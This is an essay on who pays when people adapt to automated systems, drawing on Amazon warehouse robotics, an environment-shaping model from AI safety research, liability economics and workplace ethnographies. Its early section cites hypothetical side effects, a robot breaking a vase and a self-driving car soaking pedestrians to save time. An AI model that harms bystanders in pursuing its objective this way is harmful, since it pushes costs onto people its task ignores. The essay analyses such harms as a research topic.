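# Who bears the cost of working around the side effects of automated systems

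## How workplaces are rearranged around automated systems

Automated systems seldom fit the places where firms install them, so people often change the places to suit the systems. At Amazon's parcel sorting center near the Denver airport, hundreds of wheeled robots carry packages across the floor and drop them through holes, each assigned to a postal code. Matt Simon (2019) reported in *Wired* that the company had covered the skylights above the robots because glare might throw off their sensors, while the people sorting parcels by hand across the building still had daylight. The company had also modified the air conditioners above the robots to blow sideways, since a downward gust could push a light package off a robot.

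*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) cites these alterations, along with Amazon's changes to its warehouse layouts, as evidence that modest changes to the surroundings can substantially improve a robot's performance. The paper uses "environment shaping" to mean making such changes to reduce the harm a system does without changing the system itself. Environment shaping is one kind of accommodation, which here means any change people make to their surroundings, pace or habits, such as covering a skylight or reaching faster, so that an automated system works or does less harm.

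The cost of the skylight alterations is easy to assign to Amazon, which developed the robots, runs the building and arranged the work. It is harder to identify who bears the burden of a change in how fast people work or how much they are allowed to decide for themselves.

A side effect is a harm or disruption that an automated system causes while doing its assigned task and that its objective doesn't account for. The term came into AI safety largely through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which made avoiding such effects one of the field's practical research problems. Its best-known example is a robot that breaks a vase in its path because its objective assigns the vase no value. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that speeds through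 puddles and soaks pedestrians because driving that way best serves its objective of minimizing travel time.

The Denver glare hurt the robots' performance but harmed no one, so it was not a side effect in this sense. Accommodations can improve a system's performance or protect people from it, and in a warehouse it is often hard to tell which purpose an accommodation serves. Saisubramanian and colleagues conjecture that many side effects are serious enough to need attention but too mild to justify suspending the system. In those cases the system keeps running, and the people around it adjust unless its developer can change it quickly.

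### Inside a goods-to-person warehouse

The Denver site handles parcels that have already been packed at fulfillment centers. Many of Amazon's newer fulfillment centers use a goods-to-person system, in which robots carry shelves or bins to a standing worker. Amazon acquired the technology when it bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012. The system greatly reduces walking, but according to BTW Media, it also makes the work stationary, with software controlling the queue.

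In Amazon's warehouses, goods arrive in plastic totes, and a worker stows each item in a pod, a four-sided fabric bookcase divided into bins. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon's robotics division, reports that workers stow more than 14 billion items by hand each year. Because robots drive the pods around the building, elastic bands stretch across the front of the bins to hold the goods in, and anyone who stows or picks has to work past the bands. Workers climb ladders to reach the highest bins, which are about 2.4 meters up according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese business report on Amazon's robot fleet.

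The robot that Hudson and colleagues built takes over part of this job and prioritizes the overhead bins, which makes the work safer for the people nearby. It also creates a new job for a person who unpacks the totes, checks each item for damage, removes liquids and other things the robot cannot take, and lays the rest flat on a conveyor. One person feeds three robot cells. The design target is 300 items an hour, and if that is per cell, the person must inspect and place an item every four seconds to keep all three at full speed. The designers aimed for the robot to handle 80 percent of the warehouse's items. Human stowers handle the rest, along with some items that the robot fails to turn the right way.

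Robots then carry the pods into a storage field, steering by a grid of markers on the floor. At LGA9, one of the newer buildings, Quartz found three such fields, all closed to people, with rare exceptions. This accommodation protects workers from heavy moving machinery, but it also means that a worker who needs an item has to wait for the pod instead of going to get it.

Workers pick items at stations around the edge of the field. A pod arrives, the worker finds the item, grasps it and scans it, and another pod follows. Brad Greenwood, a business professor at George Mason University, told *Ars Technica* that these robots operate physically close to people and can dictate the pace of work (Wilkins, 2026, *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots*). He sees both as breaks with a century of automation that mostly moved dangerous tasks away from workers. Someone walking the aisles controls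 part of the time between items, but at a station that time depends much more on how quickly the pods come. A visitor to one such building in 2018 saw no chairs or stools and hardly any windows, and wrote in BloombergQuint's *Inside Amazon’s Robotic Fulfillment Center* that the place felt built for machines.

Amazon has begun to automate picking with an arm called Vulcan, which reaches into the highest and lowest bins. In deployment records for January to March 2025 that Huxiu cites, Vulcan succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts to extract an item, or 90.9 percent. About 19.4 percent of requests never became attempts because the planning software failed to find a workable way in. Those picks passed to workers, and the pods had to make extra trips. The picks left to workers are likely to be awkward, with a bin that is hard to reach and an item the arm couldn't handle. When Vulcan succeeds, the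 worker doesn't have to climb a ladder or stoop, which was Amazon's stated reason for the project. But Vulcan can also raise the worker's pace. The Independent reports that a person working with it can go three times as quickly, and that much of the extra efficiency goes into faster delivery.

The packer is the last person to touch an item before it leaves. Michael Waterman, a packer at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse, learned only by trial when to grab the tape, according to North Bay Business Journal's *Inside an Amazon warehouse, robots' ways rub off on humans*. He ruined two pairs of gloves in two days by grabbing it too early, then waited so long that it lost its stickiness. He made this small adjustment on his own. Machines now do some of the packing, and Amazon has converted more than 120 of them, in over 20 US fulfillment centers, to measure an order and seal it in a paper bag cut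 to size.

Robotic arms called Robin lift many of the finished parcels, and Amazon planned early on to arrange the work around what the arms could handle. When Simon saw the prototype in Denver, a program manager explained that people received parcels in a pile that came down a chute, but the arm would get a more orderly stream. Workers would step in for parcels that were too heavy or oddly shaped.

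People have to step in at every stage when something goes wrong. Hudson and colleagues list clearing a jam, restarting a subsystem and nudging a stuck robot among the interventions that their design tries to avoid. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) explains that some failures are worse than others. If an item stays undamaged in its tote, little is lost because the robot can try again. An item on the floor may need a person to fetch it and may get in the way of other robots, and two items picked as one cause errors further down the line. A learned grasping model raised Robin's success rate from 92.28 to 93.73 percent, which meant about 16,500 fewer failures over more than a million operations, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). At the higher rate, about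 six grasps in a hundred still fail.

Amazon also adapts the robots to the people. In Denver, the routing system spreads parcels across several chutes so that none overflows, and groups them by departure time so that the workers loading boxes below don't have to hunt for them. But the two aims compete. Steve McDonnell, who managed the site, told Simon that after optimizing the robots' floor "you can make the associate's job harder below the field," using Amazon's term for a warehouse worker. He was describing one sorting center in 2019, but he was responsible for both floors, and any manager of such a building faces the same choice.

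### Software that assigns and times the work

Software can cause this kind of rearrangement without a robot. Algorithmic management is software that assigns, times, monitors or rates work, or disciplines workers, and people adjust to it much as they adjust to a pod.

Amazon's fulfillment center in Kent, Washington, which the company calls BFI4, is an early example. *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) gives its capacity as a million parcels a day. A program called AutoFlow recommended how many people should work at each station, and its first versions would send half an employee to one station and half to another. BloombergQuint reported that in the spring of 2019, executives told the managers at Kent to rely on the recommendations, which changed every 15 minutes. Managers could override the program when they saw something go wrong, but they were generally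 told to leave it alone so that it could learn from its mistakes. Shobe, who managed the shipping department, believed that the human team did better than the software and found the order hard to accept.

In that story, managers accommodated the program by giving up decisions they thought they made well, and the whole warehouse did so by putting up with bad staffing plans while it improved. A software company would normally make such improvements in testing, but here the program was tested on a working shift. Amazon's more recent Project Eluna sounds less controlling on paper. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes it as an AI model that helps operators make better-informed decisions. How much discretion it leaves them depends on what happens to an operator who ignores it.

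Automation can leave workers waiting instead of speeding them up. Truthdig's *Warehouse Diaries*, a worker's account of an Amazon site called PIT9, describes long stretches of waiting, broken by odd-sized boxes to scan, carts to push and jams to clear. The designers built in spare capacity for peak season, so for the rest of the year the workers mostly watch. The burden on them is boredom and a job with little to learn, since training is deliberately minimal.

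### The scale of deployment

By October 2026 Amazon had more than a million robots and more than 1.5 million full- and part-time workers, Wilkins reports. The robots work in more than 300 facilities, according to Chain Store Age. Most of them move things, and only a few thousand are arms that can grasp a product or a parcel. InternetUA reports a plan to more than double the number of arms during 2026. For now, most workers in these buildings mainly have to adapt to shelves and carts that arrive on a machine's schedule. Picking up after a failed grasp is a smaller part of the work, but it will grow with the number of arms unless the failure rate falls.

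### Who may pay, and in what form

The burden of working around an automated system's side effects can fall on any of five parties. One is the developer, the organization that designs and builds the system, which takes on the burden when it changes the product. Self-driving cars in Boston once stopped for seagulls that would not leave the road, until the developer added the knowledge that a car can edge forward to startle the birds. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* describes a suction-picking method for warehouses. After a trial of about 17,000 picks, the method's developers estimated that it could cut dropped items by 41 percent, leaving fewer for people to collect from the floor.

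The firm that deploys the system decides how work is arranged around it and pays for the building, the layout and the stoppages. Workers, whether employees or contractors, did not choose the system, but they bear the physical strain, lose time and have less say over the job. Customers might face higher prices or late parcels, though Amazon's customers have also received part of the gain through later cutoffs for same-day delivery. The public bears the burden when its own surroundings need to change. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein mention redesigned roads and traffic signs with barcodes, both proposed to make self-driving cars more reliable. The soaked pedestrian also bears a burden as a member of the public.

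Amazon is unusual because it both develops and uses its robots. An analyst at the research firm IDC told Simon that Amazon builds robots for its own environment, while other warehouses were using machines from outside suppliers. When Amazon's engineers leave a fault for a warehouse to work around, the cost to the business stays within the company. A warehouse operator that buys its robots has to bear that cost or persuade the supplier to fix the fault.

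Some costs are also much easier to see than others. Capital spending appears in the accounts. Amazon is investing €10 billion in its European fulfillment network, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026), though this total does not separate spending on robots from spending on the changes made to suit them. The firm also bears the loss when it stops using a system. Amazon announced Blue Jay, a set of coordinated robotic arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it in operations by February 2026.

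Faster or more repetitive work is harder to price because nobody is billed for it. Injuries are partly visible, since employers must log many cases, but their link to robots is disputed. O'Brien (2019), in *As Robots Take Over Warehousing, Workers Pushed to Adapt*, contrasts the makers' promise that robots would take over the most strenuous tasks with new stress and strain, including workers' unease near half-ton machines that direct themselves. Workers paid by the task earn nothing while they wait for the software to assign the next one. The Kent managers described a loss of discretion. Blame is the least visible burden. If the inventory database lists an item in the wrong bin and the picker's record shows only a slow or missed pick, the picker is held responsible for the database error.

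Technical writing on side effects tends to treat several of these parties as one. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's framework, the person who measures the harm, decides how much of it to tolerate and changes the surroundings is "typically the user." That fits a household with a robot vacuum cleaner, where the person who bought the machine also moves the chairs and lives with the dirty rug. In a warehouse, "the user" could mean the firm or the worker. The firm chooses the system, sets the tolerance and selects the accommodation, while the worker supplies much of it. If "the user" finds a faster pace acceptable, that may mean the firm has accepted it and the workers will make the extra effort. People on the firm's side also differ in how much they can decide. The Kent managers spoke for the company on the warehouse floor but had no more choice about AutoFlow than the people they supervised.

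## Economic models of who pays

In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's formal model of environment shaping, the user chooses an accommodation, pays for it and benefits from the result. Economists who study accidents usually start with one party causing harm to another. A warehouse has features of both situations. The environment-shaping model describes how someone chooses an accommodation, and the accident models help explain what happens when someone else bears the cost.

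### The actor-designer model

The model has an actor and a designer. The actor is the automated system, which has information about its task but none about its side effects. The designer changes the system's surroundings. The designer is normally the user, and is separate from the developer that built the system. In the paper's running example, a robot has to push a box across a room as fast as it can. It dirties a rug on the way because its model of the room leaves out the rug.

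The robot works out a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, and gives the designer some sample runs. From these the designer estimates N, the penalty for the side effects that the policy causes. If N exceeds the designer's tolerance, written δ_D, the designer goes through a finite list of possible modifications and picks the one with the highest utility:

U = (N before the change − N after the change) − C

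C is the cost of making the change, in the same units as the penalty. In the paper's simulation, knocking over a vase carries a penalty of 5 and moving the vase has a cost of 1. If the robot would otherwise certainly hit the vase, moving it has a utility of 4. Doing nothing is always an option and has a cost of 0.

The designer tries each change provisionally. The robot plans again in the altered room, and if it can no longer do its task well enough, or the harm has not fallen, the designer undoes the change and tries another. A second parameter, the slack δ_A, sets the largest acceptable loss of task performance compared with the best the robot could do in the original room. The procedure stops when the harm is within tolerance, when the options run out, or when every remaining change would cost more than the harm it removes, so some harm above the tolerance can remain.

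Saisubramanian and Zilberstein limit the model to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical and that don't prevent the robot from finishing its task. Completing the task takes priority, and the designer may not change where the task starts or what counts as finishing it. The designer's own preferences determine the penalties and the tolerance.

These choices are reasonable for a living room. In a warehouse, the slack protects the robots' throughput, but no parameter limits the burden a modification may place on any one person. That burden enters only through C, a single number that the model assumes the designer knows. The paper also restates the model as a game between two players, the actor and the designer, so a worker who has to reach faster after a layout change has no payoff in it.

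Saisubramanian and Zilberstein varied both parameters from 0 to 25 percent in a driving simulation where cars jolt their passengers by speeding through potholes. Raising the slack was the most effective way to reduce the harm. The workplace equivalent would be to let the robots run somewhat slower, which is the deploying firm's decision.

### The case for leaving the robot alone

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein argue that users can often reconfigure the surroundings much more easily than they can correct the robot's model. Most users don't know how to change the model, so they would have to stop using the robot and send it back to the manufacturer. Extensive revisions also need thorough testing before the robot can return to work, which is too much effort for a problem as minor as a dirty rug. The robot may also be unable to learn from feedback about rugs if its model doesn't represent them.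 And if a rug covers the whole floor, no policy can avoid it, but a protective sheet would still keep it clean.

The simulations partly support this argument. In the box-pushing task, a designer who had seen at most five sample runs could find a change that avoided the side effect without altering the robot's policy. A robot that learned only which of its observed actions a person disapproved of did no better than one with no feedback, because it often switched to another action that was just as bad. Feedback helped more when the robot could generalize from it.

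But the "easier for the user" comparison considers only one site. A developer who corrects the model can send the correction to every site, while each site has to move its own furniture. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein apply the same reasoning to shared surroundings. When many cars use a road, their formula adds up the reduction in harm for every car and subtracts the cost of the repair once. The simulation assigns a cost of 2 to filling a pothole and a penalty of 2 to driving fast through a shallow one, so the repair breaks even with one car and produces a net benefit with two. A correction to the robot's software would likewise be made once and benefit every site, but the model doesn't include it among the designer's options.

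Saisubramanian and colleagues write that environment shaping is unsuitable when the user can't reconfigure the environment or when the developer often updates the system. Both situations occur at work, where a picker can't move the station and staffing software that learns from its mistakes may make last month's adjustment useless.

### What the survey asked

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people on whether they would make such changes. They recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and invited 300 of them, all aged over 30, to the main survey. After discarding incomplete and hurried answers, they had 180 valid responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car.

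Most respondents would tolerate some side effects. For the household robot, which might spray water on the wall while cleaning the floor, the share was 76.66 percent. For the car, 87.77 percent would accept a bumpy ride over potholes, but only 57.22 percent would accept hard braking at stop signs.

Most respondents were also willing to help. For the household robot, 74.45 percent would lay down a protective sheet, and 92.5 percent would install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed. Of those willing to use the sheet, 64.39 percent would pay $10 for it if the manufacturer did not supply it. The corresponding figure for the $50 sensor was 62.04 percent, presumably also of those willing to use it, since no whole number out of 180 gives that share. Slightly under half of all respondents would therefore both use the sheet and pay for it.

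Even people imagining themselves as owners were less willing to make the accommodation when it cost money. The answers were also hypothetical, since nobody had to pay the $10. Still, they are fair evidence that many owners would make a small, cheap change to get more out of a product they had chosen.

The Mechanical Turk survey responses can't show what employees would accept. An owner who buys a sheet to accommodate a robot keeps the clean floor, and can get rid of the robot if the arrangement becomes tiresome. When a warehouse worker adopts a faster rhythm, the benefit may go to the firm or its customers, and the worker could be fired for refusing. The owner also lays the sheet only once, while the worker has to keep up the faster pace all shift, and the strain may not show for months. The respondents do paid work through a platform themselves, so they might have had useful views on this,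 but the questions addressed them as owners and passengers.

### When the firm chooses and workers pay

The utility formula can be split to show the difference. Write R for the reduction in harm and give each party its own part of it, R_F for the firm and R_W for the workers. Do the same with the cost, C_F and C_W. For everyone together, the utility of a modification is still U = (R_F + R_W) − (C_F + C_W). A firm that looks only at its own accounts will instead maximize

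U_F = R_F − C_F + t(R_W − C_W)

where t is the share of the workers' gains and losses that comes back to the firm through wages. If t is 1, the firm's interest coincides with the total, and it will choose as the owner of a household robot would. If t is 0, it will choose any accommodation that saves it a dollar, whatever the workers lose.

The main reason to expect t to be above 0 is the compensating wage differential, the extra pay that a worse or riskier job must offer if workers can readily choose another. In the model in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980), the wage minus the accident losses an employee expects to bear must equal what the employee could earn elsewhere. If other jobs pay $20 an hour and workers would give up $2 an hour to avoid the strain of this one, the firm has to pay $22. A change that halves the strain lets it pay $21, so the firm has a reason to look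 for such changes even if it isn't legally liable for the harm.

The differential also passes the cost on to customers. In Shavell's model, firms compete until the product's price equals its unit cost, including wages. The worker suffers the strain, the firm pays higher wages to compensate, and customers cover those wages through the price. Economists use the term "cost incidence" to describe who ends up bearing a cost after everyone has adjusted.

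The result depends on what workers know. Shavell considers three cases of what customers know about risk and shows that they carry over to employees. In one, workers know the risk at each firm, so wages reflect it and firms take the right amount of care without any liability. In another, workers misjudge the risk in general, and some take jobs that leave them worse off than their alternatives.

Suppose workers know how risky warehouses are on average but can't tell which ones are safer. Every warehouse then has to pay a wage premium that covers the average risk, so workers are no worse off than in other jobs. But a firm that makes its own site safer can't lower its wages, because applicants can't see the improvement. Without liability, no firm takes any care, even though firms could prevent the harm cheaply.

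This means t can measure either how much of their loss workers get back or how much a firm's own wage bill changes when it makes the job harder or easier. In the average-knowledge case, workers get everything back, but the individual firm's wage bill doesn't change. The firm's choice of accommodation depends on how its own wage bill changes.

Job applicants cannot easily judge how much extra pay would make up for having to adapt to an automated system. The advertisement gives the hourly rate but not the pace of the workstation, and a software update can change that pace after the worker has accepted the job. Current workers know more, but leaving has drawbacks.

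Those costs give employers market power, which Shavell's model excludes by taking the outside wage as fixed by economy-wide supply and demand. Suppose a warehouse pays everyone $20 an hour because its most mobile workers would otherwise leave. A colleague whose next-best job is worth only $17 an hour, perhaps because it is an hour's drive away, will put up with almost $3 an hour of extra strain before quitting. The firm notices the strain mainly through the workers who are about to leave. If those workers are young and find the new pace easy, pay hardly has to rise, however hard the pace is on everyone else. Market power therefore weakens compensation most when the people who bear the burden have the fewest alternatives. Labor economists have some evidence on how large t is in practice.

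### Bargaining instead of rules

A compensating wage is a kind of bargain, and the general theory of such bargains comes from the economist Ronald Coase. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected to treating a harm as something A does to B and asking only how to restrain A, because restraining A also harms A. He thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm, whether it falls on A or B.

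Ronald Coase's main example in "The Problem of Social Cost" is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbor's crops. Two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year, three destroy $6 worth and four destroy $10 worth. A fence costs $9 a year. If the rancher is liable for the damage, adding a third steer costs him another $3. If he is not liable, the farmer will pay him up to $3 not to add it, so adding it means giving up that money. The third steer therefore costs the rancher $3 under either rule, and the herd ends up the same size. With four steers and no cheaper remedy, the fence is worth building under either rule, since $9 is less than $10.

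The fence is a form of environment shaping, and Coase's argument implies that the right fence gets built whoever has the legal duty to prevent the damage. Coase is explicit that the legal rule changes only the distribution of income and wealth, not the use of resources. His result therefore makes the legal starting point more important to who pays, because bargaining doesn't undo it.

Coase argued that harm has two sides. He wrote of a case in which a neighbor's new wall trapped smoke that the man who built the wall and the man who lit the fires both caused the nuisance. Similarly, a robot that brings shelves too fast causes strain only if someone is working at the station. Shavell accepts that harm requires a victim but calls it "a misleading piece of folklore" that this makes the idea of harm ambiguous. One can say who got hurt and still ask which party should change its behavior, so Coase's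 argument need not excuse the injurer, though it can sound that way.

The argument so far assumes that bargaining costs nothing, an assumption Coase states repeatedly. He accepts that a court's decision does determine how people use their land when a bargain would cost more to arrange than it could gain. This is the more likely situation with warehouse robots. The developer has a contract with the firm but not with the workers, who may number in the thousands, and some of those who will bear the burden haven't been hired yet. A union can lower the cost of bargaining by negotiating for all the workers at once, but it usually bargains with the employer, not the employer's supplier.

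### Assigning the cost to the party that can prevent it

If the parties can't bargain, a court or legislature might try to copy the result they would have reached, as the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain his reasoning in an encyclopedia survey of liability rules. Without transaction costs, the party able to prevent an accident most cheaply would end up preventing it, so where bargaining is too expensive, the law should make that party liable, whether it is the injurer, the victim or a third party. Calabresi called this party the cheapest cost avoider. Calabresi and Hirschoff later used the idea to defend a test for strict liability, under which an injurer pays for harm regardless of how careful it was.

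The proposal suits problems that several parties could fix, because it doesn't presume that whoever caused the harm should pay. It could even make the worker responsible, since redesigning a robot would be wasteful if a picker could avoid a pinched finger by moving a hand an inch. But Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that the idea relies on the special assumption that either party can prevent the accident alone with a fixed amount of care. Many accommodations don't meet that assumption. A better gripper, for example, drops fewer items, but someone still has to pick up the rest.

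For harms that both sides can reduce, Shavell writes the total cost as

x + y + p(x, y)h

where x is what the injurer spends on care, y is what the victim spends, p is the probability of an accident, which falls as either spends more, and h is the harm. The aim is to make the sum as small as possible, which usually means some care from each. If the injurer simply pays for all harm, victims have no reason to be careful. A negligence rule solves this. The injurer pays only if its care fell below a standard, so it meets the standard to escape liability, and victims take care because they bear whatever harm remains. Strict liability also works if careless victims lose their claim.

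None of these rules compensates victims for y, the care they take to avoid injury. In a warehouse, y is the worker's accommodation of the machine, such as a slower grip, an extra glance, or the effort of keeping clear. Liability for injuries may give a firm good reason to prevent them, but it gives the firm no direct reason to spare workers the effort of preventing them. The better workers are at preventing injuries, the less the firm has to pay.

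Schäfer and Schönenberger give the example of an activity worth 100 to the injurer. Care costs the injurer 40 and the victim 30, and the accidents that still happen cost 50. The activity produces a net loss of 20, so nobody should undertake it. Under negligence, the injurer pays only for its own care and gains 60. Under strict liability, it also pays for the accidents but still gains 10. It goes ahead in both cases because it doesn't pay the 30 that the victim spends on care. In theory, a rule could make the injurer pay that too.

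That example concerns parties with no contract between them. If the victim is an employee, the firm might give up the activity because of the wages it has to pay, even where the liability rule alone wouldn't make it do so. Under strict liability, the worker bears only the 30 for care, and the firm gives up the activity once wages compensate for more than a third of that. Under negligence, the worker bears 80 for care and the remaining accidents, and wages have to compensate for more than three-quarters of it. Strict liability therefore requires a much smaller wage adjustment.

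Shavell (1980) argues that under a negligence rule, firms neglect anything the court's standard leaves out, such as research into safety technology. A court can check whether a robot had a guard, but it would struggle to determine how much the maker should have spent on inventing a better one. Strict liability avoids this problem because the injurer pays for the harm regardless of what the court could observe. US courts generally limit strict liability to activities that are both highly dangerous and uncommon, and Shavell (2018) calls the requirement that they be uncommon a serious policy mistake.

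Shavell's other point concerns durable goods, in which he includes industrial machinery. The harm depends partly on how hard the buyer runs the machine. If the manufacturer pays for every accident in which the buyer took due care, the buyer has no reason to use the machine less. Shavell therefore favors a negligence rule here, provided buyers understand the risk, because buyers who bear their own losses will moderate their use. In a warehouse, however, the firm buys the machine and sets its speed, while the workers are the ones who get hurt. Leaving the loss with the buyer's side therefore restrains the firm only to the extent that wages or the law make it bear the workers' losses.

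Shavell judges rules by their total benefits minus accident losses and the cost of preventing accidents. He sets aside fairness in distribution at the outset, so a rule can be efficient in his sense even if workers bear large costs.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented for illustration. A hundred warehouses, each owned by a different firm, use the same robot, which has a side effect that any one of three measures would eliminate. The developer can correct the robot for all the sites at a one-time cost of $300,000. A firm can install a new layout at its own site for $8,000. The workers at a site can adapt, which costs them $12,000 in strain and lost time.

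Which party is the cheapest cost avoider depends on the number of sites. Spread over a hundred sites, the developer's fix costs $3,000 per site, which makes the developer the cheapest cost avoider. With twenty sites, the fix would cost $15,000 per site, and the firm's new layout would be the cheapest option. The developer becomes the cheapest cost avoider at 38 sites.

A firm's choice depends on t, here the share of the workers' cost that it repays in wages. Letting the workers adapt costs the firm $12,000 × t, so it prefers the $8,000 new layout to this only if t exceeds 2/3, and its $3,000 share of the developer's fix only if t exceeds 1/4. One site alone would never buy the fix, since even at t = 1 the firm can solve its problem with the new layout for $8,000.

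| Share of workers' cost repaid (t) | Firm's cost if workers adapt | Firm's choice if there is no developer fix | Workers' unpaid cost per site under that choice | Sites needed before firms would gladly share the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | Workers adapt | $12,000 | No number is enough |
| 1/4 | $3,000 | Workers adapt | $9,000 | More than 100 |
| 1/2 | $6,000 | Workers adapt | $6,000 | More than 50 |
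| 3/4 | $9,000 | New layout | $0 | 38 |
| 1 | $12,000 | New layout | $0 | 38 |

Suppose t is 0.2. Each firm pays $2,400 in extra wages, and its workers bear the other $9,600. Sharing the fix would cost the firm $3,000, so it declines and saves $600. Across the hundred sites, firms save $60,000 and workers lose $960,000.

Coase would see room for a bargain here. The workers at a site and the firm would both be better off if the workers gave up between $600 and $9,600 in exchange for the fix. The workers would then be paying part of the cost of repairing a robot they don't own. If the law instead made each firm cover the full $12,000, firms would pay for the same repair themselves.

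Each of the hundred firms will pay the developer at most $2,400 for the fix, or $240,000 in total, but the work costs $300,000. A developer that surveyed these customers would reasonably conclude that the side effect wasn't worth correcting. However, four-fifths of the side effect's cost never appears in the firms' accounts.

Even when t is high enough, the firms have to act together. If the developer will send the correction to everyone once it exists, each firm would like the others to pay for it. The developer can avoid this problem by charging each site for the correction, but it has to spend the $300,000 before it knows how many will buy.

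A company that builds its own robots and runs all hundred warehouses, as Amazon does on a larger scale, needs no one else's agreement. It compares $300,000 with $1.2 million × t, so the threshold is still 1/4. Owning both the robots and the warehouses removes the coordination problem but does not change the gap between the company's costs and its workers' costs.

The thresholds depend on the period over which costs are counted. If the $12,000 is a yearly cost and the other two measures last three years, the workers' total rises to $36,000. The layout then becomes attractive when t exceeds 2/9, and the developer's fix when it exceeds 1/12. A firm that expects to replace the system within a year will still use the original figures, as will a manager with a one-year budget.

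## What ethnographers saw workers do

The economic models assign a cost to workers' adaptation but don't describe the work involved, which ethnographers have observed directly. In *Patchwork*, Fox and colleagues (2023) use the title term for the human labor that fills the gap between what AI is promised to do and what it does. They observed and interviewed workers at two US sites where people handle waste, during the rush to automate essential work in the COVID-19 pandemic. Long after the machines arrived, frontline workers there had to keep calibrating, troubleshooting and repairing them.

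Workers do patchwork when they make up for a machine that doesn't do what its makers promised, as when a janitor mops up after a stalled floor scrubber. Fieldwork has mostly recorded this kind of work, rather than accommodations to machines that perform as promised, such as a picker speeding up because a robot brings pods quickly.

In *Stories from the Frontline*, Kang and Fox (2022) followed floor-scrubbing robots at an airport in the Rust Belt, using invented names for the people and companies. The developer, Northfield Robotics, gave the airport four free robots that clean the floor and disinfect it with ultraviolet light. In return, Northfield could test early software there before releasing it more widely. The janitors, who supplied much of the labor that the trial needed, worked for a third organization, a cleaning contractor.

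The research ran from June 2020 to February 2022. The team shadowed managers and interviewed administrators and Northfield's engineers, then realized it had heard little from the janitors. It held two half-hour workshops with sixteen of them, away from a break room that was within earshot of the managers' offices. It also accompanied two staff members for half a day each.

In *AI in Context* (2019), Mateescu and Elish also studied farms and grocery stores. They did 15 interviews and about ten hours of observation in 2018, talking to farmers at a machinery show in Louisville and to unionized grocery workers and their managers in Los Angeles.

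At these sites, people prepared the surroundings for machines, watched them, rescued them, faced customers' anger about them and sometimes risked taking the blame for them. Only some of this work was part of anyone's job.

### Preparing the surroundings

The work of accommodating a robot starts in the laboratory. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* describes a robotics team cheering a success that became one second of a demonstration video. The video left out months of failed attempts and the engineers who had arranged the space around the robot's limits or done its work for it. Engineers do this as part of their paid job of making the robot succeed. Once the robot moves to a customer's site, somebody there has to take over this work.

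On the farms in Mateescu and Elish's study, the farmer usually did the extra work of accommodating automated systems. Crop-management tools and "smart" tractors could require farmers to reorganize fields to fit the machines, or rearrange barns and silos so that sensors gave good readings. Farmers also had to adjust the sensors to local conditions and interpret the data, and many lacked the internet connection that the tools needed.

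Nobody paid the farmers for this, but they stood to gain if yields rose. A farm owner resembles the user in Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's model. The owner can also decline to use the software. An industry analyst told Mateescu and Elish that most John Deere equipment comes with it already installed, with no indication of whether farmers use it.

That freedom has limits. A farmer gets about one chance a year to test a tool, and the weather can hide its effect. A yield gain of a quarter of a percent may be worth a lot to a large operation but very little to a family farm, where people still have to learn the same software.

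At the airport, the most useful preparation would probably have been to schedule the robots at night, when the building was nearly empty, because they worked best on quiet floors. Instead they ran during the day, among passengers who walked close to them, jumped in front of them or tried to ride them. Managers said this was to supplement the night crew's cleaning. But two shift managers said the airport's administrators had made the decision, and the marketing team spoke of using new technology to show passengers that it was safe to travel. Some janitors concluded that the daytime robots were just for show.

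The administrators kept the robots on the day shift even as passengers returned, which left the janitors with more watching and rescuing to do. Moving the robots to the night shift might have reduced the airport's publicity.

### Watching the machine

In the supermarkets, watching the self-checkout machines was an official job. Lisa, a cashier for 24 years, did it from a station between the rows. One side of the store had four machines and the other had six, and she hated working the side with six. Shoppers who had trouble usually froze instead of asking for help, so she had to read their body language to know when to step in, sometimes only to point out the "Credit" button. Other shoppers came over with questions, but she couldn't leave her station or look away for long.

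Managers understood that this took skill. One sales manager wanted the store's most experienced cashiers on the machines, because an inattentive attendant might let a shopper leave with unscanned goods. Yet Mateescu and Elish found that workers usually get neither recognition nor extra pay for the new skills that automation demands.

An attentive attendant can also make a machine look more capable than it is. One of the two researchers put bananas on a self-checkout scanner and was impressed when it seemed to recognize them, but the attendant had seen the bananas and entered the code from her own workstation. A manager who judges the machines by how smoothly shoppers get through could make the same mistake, and might decide that one attendant can handle a few more machines.

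No one at the airport had the job of watching the robots. Janitors described a "guessing game" about where the robots were and whether they were still running. They had assumed that Northfield's technician would keep track of them, but he visited only on certain days. Several janitors asked the airport to hire someone just to monitor the robots.

### Rescuing it

The airport robots halted abruptly, jerked back and forth when people passed on both sides, and spilled water when they stopped. A new sign on the planned route could stop a robot. Janitors who found a robot in trouble had to radio a shift manager, because only one or two managers had received dedicated training. Janitors also got unexpected calls to clean up after the robots, although they were already supposed to complete four rounds of their assigned route in an eight-hour shift.

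One janitor complained that the robots added ten minutes to the daily routine, which is about 2 percent of a shift, or 8 percent if the delay recurs on every round. If sixteen janitors each lost ten minutes a day, together they would lose 2 hours and 40 minutes, a third of a shift. On time alone, a full-time robot minder would be worth hiring only if each janitor lost at least half an hour a day.

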